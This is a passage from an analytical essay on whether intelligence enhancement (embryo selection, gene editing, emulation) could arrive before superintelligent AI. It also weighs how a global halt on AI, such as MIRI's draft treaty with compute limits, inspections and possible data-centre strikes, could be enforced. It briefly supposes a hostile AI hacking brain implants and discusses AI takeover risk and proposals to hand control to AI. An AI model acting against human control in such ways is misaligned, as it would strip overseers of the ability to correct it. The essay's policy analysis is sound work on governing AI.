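The test makes large, easy gains unlikely but not impossible. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Algernon's Law*, drew a similar conclusion from his own rule about evolution, and used the word "Algernon" for anyone whose mental enhancement comes with a drawback. He was willing to consider accepting a drawback, since he subtitled the page a practical guide to enhancing intelligence by brain surgery.

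By 2009 he was more worried about what such changes might do to a person. He argued in an essay that each part of the brain evolved to work with the others as they are, so improving one part could upset the rest. One of his examples was Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that makes people unusually sociable and trusting. According to one theory, the front of their brain is too large relative to the rest, so social feelings overwhelm ordinary caution. Enlarging the same region to increase someone's intelligence might make them friendlier to strangers instead.

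Yudkowsky also feared that people might not notice if their goals changed gradually. One of his readers replied that everyone's values change over a lifetime, and that most people are glad of it. That is true of changes such as learning to like opera, but a person who lost the capacity for sympathy might not miss it and would still be more dangerous than before.

The 2009 essay, which seems to conflict with his present hopes, was mainly about ordinary people trying to turn themselves into superintelligences. He and Soares now want a much smaller change, just large enough for researchers to work out how to build an aligned machine. They expect people who are only modestly smarter to keep their ordinary motives. That is reasonable for a level of intelligence that somebody could have been born with, since most people that smart are decent, but it is less certain for minds beyond Einstein's.

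### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the one method already on sale. A couple having fertility treatment (IVF) produces several embryos. A company reads the DNA of each and calculates a polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants to predict a trait such as intelligence. The parents choose the embryo with the best score.

Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated how much this could achieve. They assumed that the genetic part of IQ varies among a couple's embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points. (The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average, and for IQ in the whole population it is 15.) If genes explain half of the variation in IQ, and brothers and sisters differ half as much genetically as strangers do, as measured by variance, then the spread among siblings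 is

√(½ × ½ × 15²) = 7.5 points.

The best of ten random values is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a perfect predictor, choosing the best of ten embryos would therefore gain

1.54 × 7.5 ≈ 11.5 IQ points.

Real predictors are imperfect, and their makers can easily overestimate their accuracy. Genetic variants that are common in rich families may correlate with high test scores even if they have no effect on the brain, because rich children have other advantages. As *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains, a couple's embryos all come from the same family, so companies have to test their predictors on siblings to find out how much predictive power remains within families.

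Researchers developing a commercial score published such a test in 2026. They compared 4,642 pairs of siblings from the UK Biobank, a large British medical database, and 736 pairs of American children. In the British sample, the score kept 88% of its predictive strength within families. After they corrected for the unreliability of short intelligence tests, a score one standard deviation higher went with intelligence about 0.45 standard deviations higher.

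The scores of siblings vary about 0.71 times as much as the scores of strangers. Among embryos, the differences that this predictor can detect therefore have a spread of

15 × 0.448 × 0.71 ≈ 4.75 points.

That is 63% of the 7.5 points a perfect predictor would detect, so the gain from choosing among ten embryos falls to 63% of 11.5, or about 7.3 points. Extra embryos soon add little, as these average gains in IQ points show:

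| Embryos to choose from | Perfect predictor | Best predictor of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 8.7 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 11.5 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 14.0 | 8.9 |
| 100 | 18.8 | 11.9 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 | 15.4 |

Earlier estimates were lower. With the predictors available in 2019 and a typical number of embryos, geneticists expected a gain of about 2.5 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, by a sceptical geneticist, put the maximum gain from ten embryos at about six points. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* had given a limit of nine. Selecting embryos with the 2026 score would gain 5.8 points without the correction for unreliable tests, which is close to the sceptic's maximum, so much of the remaining disagreement is about that correction. The correction seems justified, because the British test had only 13 questions and parents care more about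 a child's ability than about their result on a short test.

There are better reasons to doubt the 7.3-point figure. The researchers kept their method secret for commercial reasons, so nobody else can check the score's accuracy. One of the journal's three reviewers recommended rejecting the paper unless they disclosed the method. The researchers also found that the score had only about two thirds of its usual strength in African Americans, which would reduce their gain to under five points. The best embryo also doesn't always become a baby. If each embryo has a 60% chance, and the parents try the next best after each failure, the average gain from ten embryos falls to about 5.9 points. Few couples have ten healthy embryos.

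Live Science (2026) reports that there is no agreed standard for how accurate a prediction must be before clinics use it, and that companies have little obligation to reveal the studies behind their products. In *Want a tall, smart child?*, Polyakov (2026) considers the benefits likely to be minimal and the risks real, which is a fair judgement for a single family. The sceptical geneticist notes that one person's IQ scores typically differ by eight points between tests taken a month apart.

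A small average gain matters more in a large population, because it greatly increases the number of people at the top. If the average rose by 7.3 points and the spread stayed the same, about seven times as many people would have an IQ above 160. But some people that clever already exist, and Yudkowsky and Soares want people cleverer than anyone who has lived. Starting with brilliant parents would help, though less than one might expect, because the children of exceptional people are usually closer to the average than their parents.

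The evidence on side effects is fairly encouraging. The 2026 researchers compared their score with 20 psychological traits in American children. Higher scores went with fewer symptoms of attention disorders and psychosis, and there was no sign of more autism. SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* reports one company's finding that selecting embryos against one illness often lowers the risk of others. This fits Bostrom and Sandberg's test, because selection only picks gene combinations that could have occurred by chance. However, British siblings with higher scores weren't detectably happier, so the case for enhancement can't assume that cleverer people enjoy life more.

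### Larger changes

Bigger gains would need repeated selection. *Iterated embryo selection* describes a procedure in which scientists would choose the best embryos, turn their cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and choose again. Many generations of selection could take place in a laboratory within a fraction of one human childhood. Five rounds, each as effective as the first, would add about 36 points. In practice the gains would shrink, because every round would also favour variants mistakenly scored as beneficial, and the useful variation would begin to run out. Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years, and thought that eggs and sperm made from stem cells could increase those effects.

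Gene editing would let scientists change an embryo's DNA without waiting for chance to produce a good combination. One entrepreneur in the field has calculated that existing human genetic variation is enough to produce a predicted IQ of about 1,700. He added up the effects of some 20,000 variants, assuming each would contribute the same amount however many others were present. He concedes that it might not be possible to make such a person, and suspects that even an IQ of 300 would require changes to other parts of human nature. He compares the possibilities to chickens, which farmers have bred to be far heavier than their wild ancestors. Many of those chickens have serious health problems, which he blames on farmers caring more about meat than health.

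The practical difficulty is the number of edits. Suppose each one adds a tenth of an IQ point. A gain of 30 points then takes 300 successful edits, and if every edit has a 0.1% chance of damaging something important, the chance of avoiding all damage is

0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 74%.

No responsible doctor would accept a 26% chance of harming a healthy child. Scientists also often know only that a variant lies near the one that affects intelligence, and editing the wrong variant would do nothing useful. SynBioBeta reports the industry view that editing many genes at once is quite a few years away.

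Yudkowsky has suggested editing the genes of adults because it would avoid the wait for a child to grow up, though he admits that it is unlikely to work. The treatment would have to reach billions of brain cells. And many of the genes that influence intelligence may have their effect while the brain is developing, so changing them at 35 could be too late.

Brain implants would work on adults too. Those in human trials let paralysed people move a cursor by thinking, which restores a lost ability but doesn't make anyone better at mathematics. An implant that enlarged working memory might improve mathematical ability. But if most of the extra thinking happened in the electronics, engineers would have to align the electronics as well, and a hostile AI might hack the device.

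Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in enough detail for a computer to run a working copy of it. A copy of a trusted scientist would keep that scientist's motives, if the scan was good enough, and could run much faster than the original. At 100 times normal speed, it would do 30 years of work in less than four months. By 2024, scientists had mapped the connections in a whole fruit fly brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a map of the connections isn't enough to reproduce what the cells do. Copies could also multiply and modify themselves quickly, which would pose some of the same dangers as AI.

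| Method | What it might achieve | When the people could be at work on alignment | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embryo selection | About 7 IQ points from ten embryos | Around 2050 if parents start now | The gain is small |
| Repeated selection | Perhaps tens of points | At least 20 years after it works | Making reliable eggs and sperm from stem cells |
| Editing embryos | Possibly more than any natural combination | At least 20 years after it works | Hundreds of safe edits in one embryo |
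| Editing adults | Unknown | Soon after it works | Changing a brain that has already developed |
| Brain implants | Unknown | Soon after they work | No implant has yet raised intelligence |
| Whole brain emulation | The same mind, but much faster | Soon after it works | Scanning and understanding a human brain |

The best-understood methods are slow, and the fast ones don't exist yet. Yudkowsky and Soares have spoken to biotechnology researchers who see promising approaches in the near term, and they suggest that narrow AI built for biology might speed up the work. Such AI could shorten the years of laboratory research, but enhanced children would still take just as long to grow up.

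### Twenty years against one

If parents select an embryo in January 2027, the child will be born that autumn, turn 20 in 2047 and might finish a doctorate around 2052. Even a prodigy who began useful research at 16 would not start until 2043.

AI may not take nearly that long. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) work with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they predicted in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, unless people deliberately slowed development. They mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give it up, even if those researchers were the best in the world. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

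Until then, even the member of the group who expected the fastest progress had given only an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because of an estimate by METR, the independent evaluator. METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI had caused around 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model.

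Their forecast is uncertain. METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration of anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The forecasters published quickly, warned of possible errors and could not fully explain why their model had failed. Their simpler methods gave dates from the middle of 2027 to the middle of 2028. But the comparison with embryo selection holds even if the forecast is ten years too early, because AI would still surpass the best researchers while the child is in primary school.

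Yudkowsky and Soares accept this, which is why they say enhancement can't protect anyone from an AI built in 2028 or 2032. If the enhanced researchers start work around 2052 and need ten years, governments must keep superintelligence from being built until about 2062. (Lifland and colleagues also want the industry to pause, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on course to align a superhuman AI researcher.)

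A wait of that length changes the calculation for people alive now. Suppose the risk from superintelligence is 50% today and a 30-year halt would reduce it to 5%. On Bostrom's assumptions, an immediate launch gives people a life expectancy of 700 years. With his yearly death rate of 2.5%, only 47% of them would survive the halt, and waiting would give them

40 × (1 − 0.47) + 0.47 × 0.95 × 1,400 ≈ 650 years.

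Waiting would therefore be slightly worse for them, even though it removed nine tenths of the risk. With today's death rate of about 0.8% a year, waiting would be clearly better, at up to about 1,070 years. Yudkowsky thinks the starting risk is far above 50%. If he is right, an immediate launch is worth little and waiting is better under either assumption.

Enhancement research can be worth funding even if a halt is unlikely. If there is a 10% chance that AI stalls, or that governments hold it back, for 30 years, smarter researchers could be very valuable in that case, and starting now would make them available sooner. The research also costs little by the AI industry's standards. But it gives no protection in the other 90% of cases. Using smarter people to make superintelligence safe depends on governments halting its development for about a generation, starting before any of those people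 are old enough to help.

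## Whether a halt can be enforced without dangerous power

A halt long enough for enhanced researchers to grow up would require someone with the power to stop every company and government from building a superintelligence. This is awkward for a movement that began among libertarians on the Extropians mailing list. Some of its members now think only such power can save humanity, while others fear that power nearly as much as they fear superintelligence.

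### Acting before the first disaster

In 2002 Bostrom argued that countries should be ready, as a last resort, to attack a state that refused to control a technology that could end human life. He imagined that a laboratory had just built an assembler, a machine that makes objects atom by atom, and that other laboratories would soon have them too. Designs for self-replicating weapons were already online. He wanted countries to limit and monitor the use of assemblers until somebody had built a reliable defence. A country that refused to join would face persuasion first, then threats, and finally force.

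Bostrom considered it an act of aggression for a country to go ahead without safeguards, since that would endanger the rest of the world more than firing several nuclear missiles in random directions. He said an attack to stop it should be no larger than necessary, and that the attackers might owe compensation to the country's people, most of whom would have done nothing wrong. He also wanted the public to discuss such cases in advance, because democracies find it hard to act before a danger has shown itself.

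This is persuasive if the facts are as he describes them, but governments rarely know so much, and a rule that allows attacks on suspicion will sometimes lead to attacks on the innocent. A year after his paper appeared, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

### A world with a black ball in it

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to pulling balls out of an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks people have avoided one mainly through luck. For instance, if anyone could have made an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery, no ban would have kept the secret for long.

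He hypothesises that continued progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless states become far better at policing individuals and cooperating with one another. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity. He argues that it would be unreasonable to feel confident that the hypothesis is false, but he doesn't claim that it is true.

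If destroying a city were easy and one person in a million would do it, there would be 8,000 attackers, and eight cities would still be destroyed if police stopped 99.9% of them. Bostrom therefore describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI examines the recordings, and officers can send a drone or the police. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person each year, less than 1% of the world's economic output.

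Bostrom warns that this system could protect despots from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He doesn't recommend building the system or say whether its benefits outweigh these dangers.

Mass surveillance is also harder to justify for AI than for home-made plagues. Training one of the most advanced models takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity, so at least for now, inspectors can monitor the data centres without monitoring most people.

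### What the treaty would control

Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions. He and Soares later set out how this might work in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (If Anyone Builds It). Their MIRI colleagues Scher, Abecassis and others (2025) proposed a similar plan, led by the United States and China, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condensed that proposal.

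Both plans would prohibit using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model. Developers would need approval for runs above 10²², but smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, used about four times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a building open to inspectors.

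Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. If they ran at half that speed, reaching the upper limit would take

10²⁴ / (8 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years.

An unwatched cluster of this size therefore poses little threat at first. But Scher and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to about a third of the previous year's figure each year. After four years, the same cluster could train an equally capable model in 18 days. Eventually an ordinary home computer would be enough, and a government would have to monitor people's homes to enforce the limit.

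To prevent this, both plans also restrict research. The draft treaty restricts work on better training methods, more efficient chips, and kinds of AI other than machine learning. An international agency could interview researchers and track their jobs and whereabouts. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, so the surveillance would be heavy for them but would not extend to billions.

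The research rules could cover both Goertzel's Hyperon and the more understandable kind of system that Yudkowsky hopes enhanced researchers will one day build. The agency could permit such work under supervision, but its officials would then decide who was allowed to look for a safe design.

### Bombing a data centre

The draft treaty recommends sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations before any use of force, except in emergencies. If these failed, members could sabotage computers, seize chips or destroy data centres, including those of countries that never signed. The treaty forbids members to use such action as an excuse to annex territory or overthrow a government. Members would also promise not to retaliate against a measured strike. According to Mindplex, Yudkowsky said in the January debate that he would count the policy as a success if humanity survived, even if the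 policy caused a conventional war.

Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objects that the United States and China are the countries most likely to bomb each other's data centres, and that an attack by either would start a war between nuclear powers. The danger is smaller if they act together against a third country, as Yudkowsky suggested in the debate. But one of the two might itself break the treaty, and a government that had broken the treaty's main rule might well break its promise not to retaliate.

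Suppose a nuclear-armed country breaks the halt, and bombing its AI project would end the project but carry a 10% chance of a war that killed two billion people. The strike would then cause 200 million expected deaths. If the project had a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, leaving it alone would cause 80 million expected deaths, so the strike would be reckless. If the chance were 50%, leaving it alone would cause four billion, far more than the strike. Yudkowsky's willingness to bomb data centres therefore depends heavily on his near certainty that superintelligence would kill everyone, which few governments share.

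### Power that nobody can take back

The global authoritarian regime feared by More could permanently end human freedom. Cautious transhumanists can't dismiss this as an ordinary drawback, because they count permanent dictatorship as an existential disaster too. *AI pause will likely backfire* also argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would make permanent tyranny unacceptably likely. Chilson calls Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal "astoundingly casual authoritarianism" and expects it to put the world on a permanent wartime footing.

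Suppose a halt would cut the chance of extinction from 20% to 8%, but bring a 5% chance of permanent tyranny if humanity survived. The total chance of existential disaster would fall from 20% to

8% + 92% × 5% ≈ 13%.

If enforcing a halt carried a 5% risk of tyranny, and tyranny were as bad as extinction, the halt would be worthwhile only if it cut the chance of extinction by more than about five percentage points. If it cut that chance from 3% to 1%, the total risk of catastrophe would rise from 3% to about 6%. Two people who fear tyranny equally can therefore disagree about a halt because they disagree about how likely AI is to cause extinction.

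Scher and colleagues reply that racing is the greater threat to freedom. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. This argument doesn't fit easily with their main fear, that nobody can make a superintelligence obey. But it is a good answer to someone who thinks alignment is easy, because that person should worry about who will control the superintelligence. More could respond that competing companies would restrain one another, provided none of them got far ahead.

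The text of the draft treaty gives More a stronger argument. It has unlimited duration, which, as Bostrom points out, is odd for people who seem to want superintelligence eventually. A majority of the treaty's 15-member council could adjust the technical limits, but ending the basic prohibition would take an amendment, and any member country could block it. If 190 countries each had a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them would is

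0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 15%.

A country could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would have to give up its large clusters and chip-making equipment, and others could still attack it if it tried to build a superintelligence. A better treaty might expire every ten years unless two thirds of its members renewed it. That would make a mistaken ban easier to end, but it could also end a necessary one too early.

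Arms control agreements have more often failed by collapsing than by lasting too long. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, for example, had unlimited duration, but the United States withdrew in 2019, citing Russian violations.

### Pauses that make things worse

Bostrom warned in 2026 that "poorly implemented pauses could do more harm than good". A pause would eventually give the lead to whoever ignored it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A joint American and Chinese pause might last a couple of years before somebody else reached the same point.

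A pause that stopped training but not chip production could also end badly. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, developers would have 32 times as much computing power after five years, and could make very rapid progress as soon as the pause ended. The MIRI plans are meant to prevent this by covering every country and also restricting chip development. Destroying the existing chips would be safer still, because anyone who cheated might then need a decade or more to rebuild them, but it would also take away today's useful AI.

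A mild pause may only change who wins the race, but the measures that would make a pause effective are the ones More fears.

Governments may never get to the point of deciding whether to enforce a halt. A Mindplex writer who criticises the campaign against superintelligence recalls that more than 30,000 people signed a letter in 2023 asking for a pause, and that the big AI companies carried on. That is good evidence that companies won't stop when asked, but weaker evidence of what they would do if the law required it. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist yet.

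### Whether a ban would spread to enhancement

Many transhumanists also worry that governments that learned to prohibit AI would prohibit human enhancement next. Arguments against one are easy to apply to the other. In 2010 the bioethicist Nick Agar argued that radically enhanced people would become a hostile, alien overclass. Hughes (2026), in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans*, thinks this is a weak argument against gradual, democratic enhancement but a strong one against machine minds. A bioconservative who agreed with Hughes about machines could still use the argument against enhanced humans.

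Nuclear history is fairly reassuring about whether controls on a dangerous technology can leave room for peaceful uses. American law made most information about atomic energy secret in 1946, but Congress loosened the rules in 1954 so that private companies could build power stations. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 members, affirms that countries should have access to peaceful nuclear technology. The history is less reassuring about enforcement. India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the treaty and built bombs anyway, and North Korea signed it and then left. The world has survived having nine nuclear powers, but Yudkowsky thinks it couldn't survive even one superintelligence, so on his view a halt would need stricter enforcement.

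The attempt to ban human cloning worldwide shows how widening a ban can prevent agreement on it. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning babies, a practice hardly any country wanted to defend. The United States and others insisted that the treaty also ban cloning embryos for medical research. The negotiations failed, and in 2005 the United Nations adopted only a non-binding declaration. Britain, meanwhile, banned cloning babies but allowed the research.

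Gene editing offers some evidence on both sides. After the scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, a Chinese court sent him to prison. Doctors elsewhere continued to edit the cells of consenting patients, and regulators approved one such treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023. Embryo selection remains legal in the United States. But an American budget rule against inheritable changes to embryos also blocks mitochondrial donation, a procedure allowed in Britain that helps women avoid passing on certain serious diseases.

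These cases suggest that a ban is most likely to spread to similar technologies when its wording is broad. The draft treaty defines AI very broadly, as a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning or learning. A computer copy of a human brain would fit that definition, but embryo selection would not. AI for genetic research might need an exemption, which the treaty's council could grant by a two-thirds vote.

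### The milder measures of 2026

In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Like Buterin's proposal for reducing the world's computing power in an emergency, this would make a slowdown possible without committing anyone to it.

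Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block dangerous training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. A 75-day wait would add about a year over five generations of models.

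The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the companies signed in September.

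In *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026), the Prime Minister's Office reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, had called for countries to agree on a lasting principle that humans must always keep control of AI. He plans to seek an international agreement on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks.

| Measure | Whom it would satisfy | Who would object |
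|---|---|---|
| Tools for pacing AI | Bostrom and Buterin, who want the option of slowing down at the right moment | Accelerationists; Yudkowsky would want governments to use the tools at once |
| Amodei's legislation | People who accept the danger but think careful companies should keep building | More, over the power to block training; Yudkowsky, because building continues |
| The Accord's audits | More, in part, since the commitments are voluntary and need no new ministry | Yudkowsky, because an audit doesn't stop anyone |
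| Permanent human control | Bioconservatives, and most people who want AI to remain a tool | Successionists, and anyone who hopes to hand power to a benevolent AI |

Burnham's principle may eventually divide the cautious transhumanists too. Yudkowsky can support it today, but ordinary humans might not be able to control even the friendly superintelligence he eventually hopes for. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community supports handing over control to AI. If this one writer's estimate is roughly right, many people working on AI safety disagree with Burnham about the goal.

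According to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He meant that established companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. Accelerationists would agree, and the accusation fits More's distrust of regulators, which draws on the work of the economist Gordon Tullock. The charge is plausible for the paperwork. A company with billions in revenue could easily afford a $20 million compliance bill, but the same bill could ruin a start-up if the rules applied to it. The waiting period is harder to explain this way, because it would hold back the leading companies, including Amodei's own, and give their rivals two or three months to catch up.
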